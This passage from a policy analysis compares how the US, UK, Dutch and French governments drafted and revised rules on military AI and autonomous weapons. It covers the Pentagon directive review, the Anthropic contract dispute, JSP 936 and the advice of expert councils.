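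The article does not mention a revised directive, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The command's weapons will have to comply with whichever version is in force when they come up for review, and there could be many such weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had been leading the department's drone effort, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for it for 2027.

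### Who is advising on the revision

NSPM-11 gives no board a role in the revision. It names only the secretary for Directive 3000.09, although it lists the officials drafters must coordinate with or consult on a separate policy for AI in national security systems. The office of the under secretary for policy issued the 2023 version of the directive and would normally draft its successor, with help from the internal working group on autonomous weapons.

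The obvious outside adviser was the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which the department had created by merging the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. Trump signed the memorandum when the board's charter was 100 days old. No public evidence shows that anyone asked the board to study the directive.

The charter makes such a request less likely because the under secretary for policy, whose office is responsible for the directive, cannot give the board a task and would have to persuade one of the three officials who can. In 2012 the board that studied autonomy and the office that wrote the rule worked in different parts of the Pentagon, and the merger has not fixed this. The merger also means that a secretary can no longer ask one board of scientists and retired officers and another of technology executives, and compare their answers.

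A board also could not have done a full study in time. The Defense Science Board's first report on autonomy took 28 months from its terms of reference, and its second took 19. The Defense Innovation Board took 15 months to produce its AI principles. The merged board could have commented on a draft, but its members must normally deliberate in public, and the department might not want a public argument about an unfinished weapons rule.

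A section in the negotiated text of the 2027 defence bill would establish the merged board in statute. If that section becomes law, the board should be harder to abolish, but the secretary could still ignore it unless required to consult it or answer its reports.

### Advice that nobody asked for

Three pieces of outside advice became public in the weeks after the order, and an imaginary case helps to compare them. An American unit in an allied country runs software that combines radar, drone video and intercepted radio signals. The software classifies five lorries on a road as part of an enemy rocket unit and, without anyone approving the choice, sends the five nearest drones, one to each lorry. Each drone can attack only the lorry assigned to it.

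Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) objected to the "compressed, 90-day deadline" and asked six questions about friendly fire, civilian harm and what allies know of autonomous weapons on their territory. He sent copies to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and to the head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

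Gallego's most original point is that an enemy might cause an accident on purpose. In his example, an enemy who had worked out what the software looks for could transmit military radio signals from a convoy of aid lorries. The drones would kill aid workers, and the host government might close the American base, which could be worth more to the enemy than destroying the drones. The present directive requires tests against an adversary who adapts, and safeguards against tampering, but it does not tell reviewers to consider whether an accident could lead to the loss of an American base. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this danger but proposed no wording, so his letter can improve the rule only if officials take up the question.

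He had received no reply when he spoke to a reporter about a week later, before his deadline of 26 June, and it is unclear whether one came afterwards. The department did give the reporter a statement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong, because the directive has never required a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service describes autonomous weapons under it as "human out of the loop". If the official were right, Pentagon policy would prohibit the five drones in the example, but three senior officials could approve them.

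Such a requirement would be a large change, but a loosely worded press statement is poor evidence that the revised text will include it.

Noah Tan's July article in Just Security argued that the directive's definitions need refining, not replacing. For example, his case of the scattered tank formation shows that the directive does not specify how long an operator's selection of a group remains valid. The drones would face the same problem if an officer selected the five lorries and they then drove into a town full of similar ones. The Pentagon could fix this fairly easily, for instance by requiring the drones to keep the group in continuous view or by limiting the time between selection and attack. Tan leaves the choice of rule to the drafters.

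The other gap concerns planning software. Scale AI, a defence supplier, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that works through several steps and proposes courses of action to a commander. Tan finds it unclear how the directive classifies such software. In the example, the drones would probably count as semi-autonomous if an officer approved the software's list with one click, even without looking at the evidence. Tan asks the Pentagon to classify these systems but does not suggest a category.

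Tan's article also contains an example of the confusion he wants to end. He writes that, on a natural reading of the directive, the American military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. The directive sets out how officials can authorise them, but does not record whether they have.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, goes further and proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". The agent could then be the whole chain of software that detects a target, chooses it and assigns a drone to strike it.

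Bondar and Mande draw on the war in Ukraine, where a strike by one small drone can take three to six people to carry out and Ukrainian forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine manages its drones with a program called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. Bondar and Mande expect such software to choose targets without an operator soon.

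The CSIS proposal deals best with the case of the five lorries, because its definition would stop a programme office from arguing that neither the software nor the drones were an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, the office could make that argument on the grounds that the software doesn't carry a warhead and the drones don't choose their targets. The argument is weak, since only a person counts as an operator under the directive and no person selected the lorries. But the programme office makes the first decision about whether a weapon is exempt from review, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

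The new definition would not help much if an officer had five seconds to approve each strike, because it covers only systems that act without further intervention, and a hurried click counts as intervention. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. A person who approves targets from outdated data can still make that mistake under the new definition. Elsewhere, Bondar and Mande write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is far broader and might include the software that maintains the maps. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions.

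A substantial change to a reviewed weapon's algorithms requires another review by three of the department's most senior officials. If that rule applied to software that engineers update every few weeks, the officials would either do little else or stop looking closely. Bondar and Mande, who want the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, do not explain how to avoid this. The department could approve the software for certain targets and places, and require a new review only when someone wanted to use it beyond them.

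### A limit written into a contract

The AI company Anthropic tried another way to limit autonomous weapons, through the terms on which it supplied its model, Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic asked the Pentagon how it was using the model, and officials reportedly took the question as a sign that the company might try to block some uses.

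In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth had already told officials to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept such terms. The company was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic objected to the weapons on practical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The department mainly objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its software could support. NSPM-11 later made this objection policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which troops depend. The department's position also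 has a democratic argument in its favour, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs a software company.

Both reasons are serious, and they conflict less than the dispute makes it seem. If frontier models are unreliable, a weapon built on one should fail the directive's tests. A contractual limit matters when those tests miss a problem, when the deputy secretary waives the review, or when a later secretary rewrites the rule. As of April 2026 the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's limit would have had little practical effect at the time, but the Pentagon would not accept a limit that Anthropic controlled.

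The contract clause was stronger than the directive in some ways and much weaker in others. It bound the department only as a customer, and only for one company's model. Only Anthropic could waive the clause, whereas the Pentagon grants its own waivers under the directive. But Anthropic had to ask how Claude had been used, which showed that it was badly placed to check compliance. The company could respond to a breach by withdrawing its product, a penalty the directive lacks, but the Pentagon had three other suppliers and could retaliate.

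On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. The department's concern about depending on Anthropic was a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish the company by restricting its dealings with third parties.

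On 9 March, Anthropic filed a complaint in California and a petition with the federal appeals court in Washington. The California court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the action against the company while it considered the case. In August, the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

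On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing. They warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported in October. The worry is understandable, because almost any company that maintains software for the armed forces has some influence over that software. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

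NSPM-11 makes another attempt of this kind riskier. According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The text is a little narrower, since it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern" of acting against the policy. A company that only proposes a restriction during negotiations has arguably not done so, but few suppliers will want to rely on that distinction. A company that thinks its model is unfit for a weapon can still decline to sell it, but will find it hard to sell the model for other military work while prohibiting its use in that weapon.

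### Yearly revision against slower outside review

Some in Congress also want speed. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it. Even the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), one of the bills meant to codify oversight, would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

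The directive's history gives some support to yearly reviews. The 2012 version required senior approval of certain weapons but didn't explain how to apply for it, an omission that lasted until 2023. A review in 2013 could have corrected this by adding a paragraph. The Defense Science Board's 2016 advice on testing software that learns came eleven months before a purely administrative amendment and had no effect on it. A yearly review would at least have required someone to consider the advice again in 2018.

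CSIS also points to competition, arguing that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". This is the weaker part of its case. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, and in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". More importantly, the directive does not regulate research or experiments, so American forces can learn a good deal without changing it.

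A weapon's two senior reviews may be years apart, so if the rules change every year, engineers may design a weapon under one version and have its final review under another. Yearly revision also gives officials a regular chance to drop a safeguard, and Congress would hear of it up to a month later. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that his team drafted that version to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to write human judgment over the use of force into law.

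The Pentagon's record suggests that it struggles more with carrying out its plans than with outdated wording, so a new directive every summer will not necessarily help. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares the department's targets for its 2022 responsible AI plan with what congressional auditors found. The department aimed to finish 76 per cent of the tasks by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, but had finished only about 55 per cent by April 2026. Its AI office had counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether they made the AI more trustworthy. Officials also told the auditors that projects do not always follow the existing guidelines closely, NPR reported.

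Slower outside review also has a poor record. Boards took between 15 and 28 months, and most of their recommendations on autonomy never reached the directive. An outside study is worth the wait when the question is hard and will still matter in several years, such as whether targeting software counts as a weapon or how much human judgment is enough. It is a waste of time for job titles, forms and test procedures, which the department's own staff can review every year.

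The two are compatible because NSPM-11 requires a yearly review, not a yearly rewrite. The secretary could keep the definitions stable, give the merged board one difficult question now and consider its answer at the 2027 or 2028 review. Board members would then know when officials would next consider revising the text, which none of their predecessors could count on. The first update is the hardest to defend because it allows the largest changes, has the shortest deadline and requires no outside advice. If the Pentagon has missed that deadline to consult more widely, the delay will have improved the process.

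## A House of Lords inquiry, an outside defence review and Britain's military AI rules

British ministers normally reply in writing to parliamentary committees, which makes it easier to see what became of a committee's advice than in the United States, where the Pentagon can leave a board's report unanswered. Since 2021, the Ministry of Defence has had three main sources of advice on military AI: its own ethics panel, a House of Lords committee and an outside defence review. It adopted the principles the panel had worked on, and accepted the Lords' advice in part and the review in full.

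### The ministry's own ethics panel

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) describes the AI Ethics Advisory Panel as an informal board with no power to make decisions. The panel advised the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, who also chaired it. In June 2022 it had 15 members, all chosen by the ministry. Five worked for the ministry, and the rest included academics, a BAE Systems engineer and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36.

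The panel helped with five ethical principles that the ministry published that month. They require teams to assess a system's effects on people, make humans responsible for it, ensure that the relevant people understand it, reduce unintended bias and harm, and show that it is "reliable, robust and secure". They go further than the American principles in two places. They make people accountable for a system's "outcomes", a word the Pentagon struck out in 2020, and they require "robustness", which the Pentagon also dropped.

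The ministry credits the panel with a "crucial role", but it is impossible to tell how much of the text is the panel's work. The panel had met only three times by then. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation developed the principles with the ministry, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) explains, and more than 100 experts commented over 18 months.

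The panel advised the ministry on the ethics of AI in general but had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which the ministry published as an annex to the same document. The ministry states there that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons, does not intend to develop any, and opposes weapons that work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand.

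### What the Lords asked for

The House of Lords set up its Committee on AI in Weapon Systems in January 2023, at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It heard 35 witnesses, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations. Ministers took nearly three months to respond, although the deadline was two. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) reprints each conclusion and recommendation with an answer.

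| Recommendation | Reply, February 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused "at this time" | Ignored |
| Ensure human control at every stage, above all in selecting and attacking targets | Agreed, with the kind of control to vary by context | Modified |
| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Humans will keep political control of nuclear weapons, whatever AI the systems use | Modified |
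| Give Parliament time and information to scrutinise AI policy | Agreed on its importance; offered no new procedure | Ignored |
| Seek a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons | Existing law is enough; talks at the UN should continue | Ignored |
| Set thresholds for repeating the legal review of weapons that learn | A material change would justify a new review; no threshold | Modified |
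| Publish the ethics panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes | Agreed | Adopted |
| Publish yearly spending on AI | Too hard to separate from other costs; looking for solutions | Ignored |

"Ignored" means only that ministers did not act on the advice, since they answered every point.

The government's reply on nuclear weapons was narrower than the committee's request. The committee was worried about hacked software, corrupted training data and shorter decision times in a crisis. The government promised that a human would decide, but any of these problems could still distort the information that person relies on.

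The committee and the government agreed on the wording about human control, but ministers kept almost complete freedom to decide what it requires. They count policy, testing and training before a weapon is used, limits and monitoring during use, and investigations afterwards as forms of human control. They also expect a fast air-defence system to need more autonomy than a weapon used in a city, which is sensible. But the committee itself found "context-appropriate" control hard to define, and the government's reply set no minimum.

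The committee may not have brought about the one clear success, the publication of the panel's papers. Drone Wars UK had already obtained some of them under freedom-of-information law and put them online, and its *Military AI* (2023) reports that independent panel members had repeatedly pressed for openness. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that in September 2023, eleven weeks before the Lords reported, the chair told members that the ministry wanted to publish the minutes. The chair also mentioned the Lords inquiry, so the inquiry may have helped bring about publication before it produced any recommendations.

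The committee had also asked ministers to extend the panel's work to autonomous weapons. Ministers replied that the panel's terms of reference already covered the subject. That may be true, but less than two years earlier the ministry had written its policy on these weapons without the panel.

### The refusal to define an autonomous weapon

The committee proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. This is close to the definition the Pentagon has used since 2012. A partially autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in some of those functions.

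The ministry had told the inquiry that a narrow definition could soon be out of date, but its main objection in its formal reply was that campaigners and governments tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban. Ministers wrote that a ban would threaten British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They thought hostile states would use such a treaty to hold back law-abiding ones and then break it themselves. They also objected that the proposed wording depends on what a weapon could do and takes no account of the controls on it, so a weapon that its operators never allow to act alone could still be banned. And ministers saw little to gain, since the law of war already forbids the conduct that worried the committee.

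The committee replied that other states and organisations have flexible definitions that do not depend on a particular technology, and that Britain cannot make meaningful policy or participate fully in negotiations without a definition. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, compared the task to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. He would have accepted a provisional definition that changed with the technology (Hansard, 2024). He also cited a warning from Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor on the ministry's ethics panel, that vague terms let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without calling them autonomous.

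The ministry is right that the committee's wording could cover a weapon whose autonomous mode nobody uses, a problem that the American directive does not fully solve either. But the ministry's argument about treaties is weak, because the United States has had an official definition for more than a decade and has still opposed a ban. A government can also use a definition to decide which weapons need closer review, without prohibiting any of them.

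The committee's definition would also make it harder for the government to say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, a drawback ministers did not mention. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative on the committee, reminded the House that Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx gun, which has an automatic mode. In that mode, Phalanx would arguably be fully autonomous under the committee's definition. Another peer made the general point that the government can make its claim because it has no definition. The ministry's promise refers to weapons without appropriate human involvement, and a captain who switches Phalanx to automatic is presumably involved, so the promise is much less restrictive than "no fully autonomous weapons" suggests.

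The minister, the Earl of Minto, did not change his position. He told peers that autonomous weapons were already subject to the law of war, so defining them would not make their use any more lawful.

### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's most detailed rules on military AI are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) set policy for the whole ministry and the armed forces. Part 1, dated November 2024, is the directive, in which "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks good practice. Part 2 is guidance. The rules cover software from personnel systems to autonomous weapons, but exclude things like predictive text and low-risk office tools.

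Each major organisation in the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its projects have proper ethical checks. The organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Project teams must take legal advice, identify everyone the system may affect, and assess its ethical risks at the start and after any material change. If an AI system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is occurring, its users or developers must halt it safely until they can manage those risks.

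The assessment also determines who approves the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

The rating should reflect the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for rocket launchers and attacks any it recognises. The main danger is that it mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher, and a team might well rate that risk as severe without safeguards. The team limits the search area, raises the standard for a match and bars the drone from towns. It then rates the remaining risk as moderate, so the Army could now approve the drone itself. In the United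 States, three senior officials would have to approve such a drone, however safe its designers thought it was.

JSP 936 singles out AI that applies physical force for "special attention", but the duty to refer a project to the ministry's AI policy unit seems to depend also on how teams rate its risk. The rating method is in Part 2. *Supporting Resources*, an undated page for a training tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, describes Part 2 as unavailable to the public.

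Several of the duties match earlier advice.

| Duty | Force | Earlier advice |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the five ethical principles | Must | Ethics panel |
| State where people are involved and who is accountable, for each agreed use | Must | Lords: human control at every stage |
| Test both old and new behaviour after an update | Must | Lords: standards for testing |
| Train and supervise staff until they are competent | Must | Lords: training for operators |
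| Have an expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions | Should | Lords: human control |
| Give large or risky projects an ethics manager and independent assurance | Should | Lords: independent auditing |
| Consider support throughout a product's life when writing contracts | Should | Lords: the same |

Most of the duties that would let a second person object are recommendations. The expert check is the most worrying example, because software that ranks targets surely supports risky decisions.

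The rules' match with the Lords report is weak evidence that the report influenced them, because the ministry had begun drafting them earlier. In April 2023 officials showed the ethics panel a draft policy that described "an idealised end state", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The draft's title is redacted in the published minutes, but it was probably an early version of JSP 936, whose cover note calls the rules an "ideal end state". The panel therefore seems to have had a chance to influence the text. By May 2024 officials wanted the panel's advice on how to carry out the rules, not on their wording, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024).

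JSP 936 binds everyone in the ministry and the armed forces, and reaches suppliers through their contracts. It has no waiver procedure like the American one. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk, and under the cover note, organisations that cannot yet comply are to plan how they will. No one has to tell Parliament about either. The yearly statements go to a civil servant. Part 1 does not require anyone to publish them and sets no penalties. Although "must" is formally strict, a project can fall short of a requirement for a long time without clearly breaking the rules.

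UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organisation had appointed its senior officer by 2025. Applying the rules is harder, and Cockburn and Farrow (2026) identified practical difficulties when they reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*.

### The 2025 defence review and what followed

Three outsiders led the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025: Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. The Labour government commissioned the review after taking office in July 2024 and accepted all 62 recommendations. The reviewers wanted a rapid shift towards autonomy and AI in Britain's conventional forces. One of their main proposals was a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

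The network is due in 2027, so it cannot fairly be called late in 2026. The government has clearly delivered organisational change. On 10 June 2026 Defence Secretary John Healey and four senior colleagues wrote to all staff to announce a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), gives the taskforce four jobs: combining intelligence, understanding radio signals and other emissions on the battlefield, automating planning, and using swarms of uncrewed systems. Its budget is £100 million and ministers have exempted it from "standard financial and procedural controls", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. It is unclear whether those controls include anything in JSP 936.

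The letter also promises to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, as the last of eleven actions under "People and Culture". It does not mention JSP 936, which the ministry was due to review by November 2026.

Meanwhile, the ethics panel became less active. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) indicate that it did not meet between February and December 2025. Drone Wars UK reports that the ministry has since replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry's website still describes the panel in the present tense, but that page may be out of date.

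### Why ministers accepted one report whole and another in part

A defence ministry's preference for advice to acquire things over advice to restrain itself cannot fully explain how ministers responded to the Lords report. The report recommended both faster adoption of AI and controls on it, and ministers' answers on adoption were not much firmer than their answers on control. To speed adoption, the committee wanted better pay for AI specialists, more research, and an independent committee to overhaul how AI is bought. Ministers agreed with these aims, but on pay and purchasing they promised little more than to explore options.

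The government changed between the two reports, so Conservative ministers responded to the Lords and Labour ministers accepted the review. In the April 2024 debate, Labour's spokesperson, Baroness Anderson, had suggested an agreed framework if the government would not accept a definition. But JSP 936, which the ministry issued under Labour, does not define an autonomous weapon, although it describes autonomous systems in general and quotes NATO's definition of autonomy. This is only modest evidence that party made no difference, since Labour had been in power for just four months and inherited most of the text. The ministry's description of autonomous systems does undermine the older argument that the technology changes too fast to define.

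Who commissioned the advice explains more. Ministers chose the reviewers and set their task, whereas the Lords chose their own subject. Some of what the reviewers supported was already Labour policy. Anderson told the Lords in 2024 that a Labour government would create a military strategic headquarters and a national armaments director. The review later endorsed the government's wider programme of defence reform, according to UK Parliament's *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026). The national armaments director was also one of the people who signed the June 2026 letter. Ministers can easily accept a report that recommends what they already intend to do. The ethics panel also fits this explanation, since the ministry appointed its members, adopted the principles they had worked on and kept them out of weapons policy.

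Fear of treaties explains why ministers accepted some of the Lords' points and refused others better than who commissioned the advice does. Ministers rejected the proposed definition and the call for a swift international agreement, and would not seek a ban on AI in nuclear command. Each could have restricted Britain through negotiations it did not control. They agreed to human control, training and testing, where the ministry would decide for itself how much was enough. Their refusal to publish spending figures does not fit this pattern, but the difficulty of separating AI from other costs is a believable reason for it. Lord Hamilton made it a little easier for ministers to refuse an agreement by telling the House that he did not fully support that part of his own committee's report.

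The form of the advice also matters. A government can accept a call for more autonomy and then decide over several years how much to buy, but if the advice is to adopt a definition, anyone can check whether it is in the rules.

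## Expert councils and the governments' formal replies in the Netherlands and France

Like the British ministers who replied to the Lords, Dutch ministers answer outside advice on autonomous weapons in writing, but they also request that advice themselves, from two standing councils of experts. The councils reported in 2015 and 2021, and their view on new international rules changed between the two reports. The government then changed its position too. The French defence ministry's ethics committee made a similar distinction in 2021 between weapons to reject and weapons to accept.

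### Two councils and a letter to parliament

The Advisory Council on International Affairs advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development. The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law advises on international law. For each report, the two bodies set up a joint committee led by a retired lieutenant general that included several law professors. The first joint committee also consulted PAX, a peace organisation that campaigns for a ban on what it calls killer robots.

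The ministers of foreign affairs and defence sent the councils five questions in April 2015. The councils adopted their report that October, and Koenders (2015), the foreign minister, passed it to both chambers of parliament on 30 October, promising a government reply, which came four months later. Members of the lower house then sent written questions, which the ministers answered on 30 May 2016. An American defence board may never receive a comparable response.

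### The 2015 advice: control before launch

In *The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), the councils defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after people have decided to deploy it, selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. The Pentagon's definition lacks the last condition. The Goalkeeper, a gun that protects Dutch frigates from missiles, can select its own targets, so it would be a supervised autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not autonomous under the Dutch one because its crew can switch it off. The radar-hunting Harpy drone meets both definitions.

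The councils then asked what role people play in using such a weapon. They distinguished a "narrow loop", in which the weapon selects and attacks a particular target, from a "wider loop", the whole process by which NATO forces set objectives, choose weapons, plan an attack and assess the result. A person with no role in the narrow loop can still make decisions in the wider one, including the type of target, the area and the duration.

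Meaningful human control, in the councils' account, has three parts:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to use force lawfully.
- Designers and testers have prepared the weapon for realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, does not have meaningful control. But the councils did not require a way to call off every attack. They pointed out that people have been using weapons without perfect knowledge of the target since the catapult was invented. They preferred the word "control" to the American term "judgment" because they thought "judgment" implied only supervision.

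The councils saw no need for new law because they thought the standard followed from existing law and practice. They also advised against a moratorium on autonomous weapons, because much of the technology is civilian, states disagreed on definitions, and only five countries were known to support a moratorium or ban. The councils thought "fully autonomous" weapons, which would operate outside even the wider loop, were decades away, and they did not see why a state would want one.

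In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) accepted the definition, the idea of control in the wider loop, and the view that no new rules were needed. They also rejected in advance the development and use of fully autonomous weapons.

Suppose a commander sends a drone like the Harpy to search a valley for an hour and attack any enemy radar it detects. After forty minutes, an ambulance convoy stops beside a radar, and nobody can call the drone back. According to the councils, the commander may still have exercised meaningful human control, provided he or she took proper account of the risk to civilians when deciding to launch.

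Several parties in parliament disliked this. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the lower house's record of the written exchange, the Socialist Party asked whether people must have control at the moment of selection and attack. The ministers answered no, because weapons that select and attack targets themselves already existed. They would accept autonomy at that moment if humans had enough control before and after it and the use was lawful, though they thought very few situations met these conditions with the technology of the time. When asked where meaningful control ends, they said they could not draw an exact line.

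Another party, D66, relayed PAX's objection that criteria set in advance can quickly go out of date in battle. The ministers replied that the commander must weigh that risk beforehand and not use the weapon if it is unsuitable. That instruction is sensible, but it depends on the commander foreseeing what might change. PAX, which published *Killer robots het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* ("the cabinet does not see the problem") in 2016, also had a moral objection that better foresight would not answer. It argued that even if such weapons could one day obey the laws of war, people should not leave decisions over life and death to a machine.

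The Dutch government's interpretation of "meaningful human control" is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both allow a weapon that chooses its own target after launch, as long as a commander has thought carefully about launching it.

### The 2021 advice: ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The 2015 report ended by advising the government to look at it again in five years. The Dutch government's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020) cited that advice and asked the councils for an update. They delivered *The Importance of Regulation and Investment* in December 2021.

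In the new report, the councils called on the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. They wanted more investment and tighter regulation for all other autonomous weapons, which the ministers call "partially autonomous". The English version of the report calls them "semi-autonomous", but uses the term much more broadly than the Pentagon does. The councils suggested putting both the ban and the regulation into a new protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

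The councils wanted governments to put a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons in writing because the scale of investment, by armed groups as well as states, had changed since 2015. They wrote that the law had not changed in that time, and they believed it already implied a prohibition. They had already considered such weapons unlawful because the weapons cannot weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. They expected international rivalry to make agreement on a ban less likely.

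The councils also gave a fuller account of control, dividing it among the people who design, buy and use a weapon instead of describing humans as "in" or "on" the loop. Designers decide what an operator can see and whether an override exists. Buyers test the weapon and have lawyers review it. Commanders and operators decide on each use and monitor the weapon. The more autonomous the weapon, the earlier in this process people have to exercise control. The councils still did not settle whether an operator must approve each target or only be able to block an attack.

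The report's weak point is that it defines the weapons to be banned inconsistently. The councils adopted a five-level scale of autonomy from three academics and treated the fifth level as fully autonomous and unlawful. At that level, a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, according to goals that people set when they plan the mission or activate the weapon. The Harpy, which has existed for decades, seems to fit this description, yet the same chapter lists it as partially autonomous. Elsewhere the councils describe fully autonomous weapons as ones that learn their own rules, which would limit the ban to machines that nobody has built.

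### What the ministers accepted

The ministers replied to the second report on 17 June 2022. In the table, "adopted" means that the government included the advice in its stated position, which is not necessarily a rule for the armed forces.

| Year | Advice | Ministers' reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Use the working definition of an autonomous weapon | Accepted | Adopted |
| 2015 | Require meaningful human control in the wider loop | Accepted | Adopted |
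| 2015 | Do not support a moratorium for now | Agreed | Adopted |
| 2015 | Make such control the benchmark in legal reviews of weapons | Endorsed the reviews; promised to state, when buying a weapon with autonomous functions, that lawyers had reviewed it | Modified |
| 2015 | Test weapons in realistic conditions | Called this existing policy | Adopted, but not new |
| 2021 | Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted "in full" | Adopted |
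| 2021 | Base regulation of other weapons on meaningful human control | Accepted, without a definition | Modified |
| 2021 | Press other states to review weapons and publish the results | Accepted in part; no compulsory full publication | Modified |
| 2021 | Have the weapons-review committee coordinate talks with companies and scientists | Refused, as a distraction from its legal task | Ignored |
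| 2021 | Use only AI that people can explain | Accepted; guidelines and audits under way | Adopted |
| 2021 | Agree design standards with companies and universities | Accepted; pointed to research and a verification system in development | Diverted |

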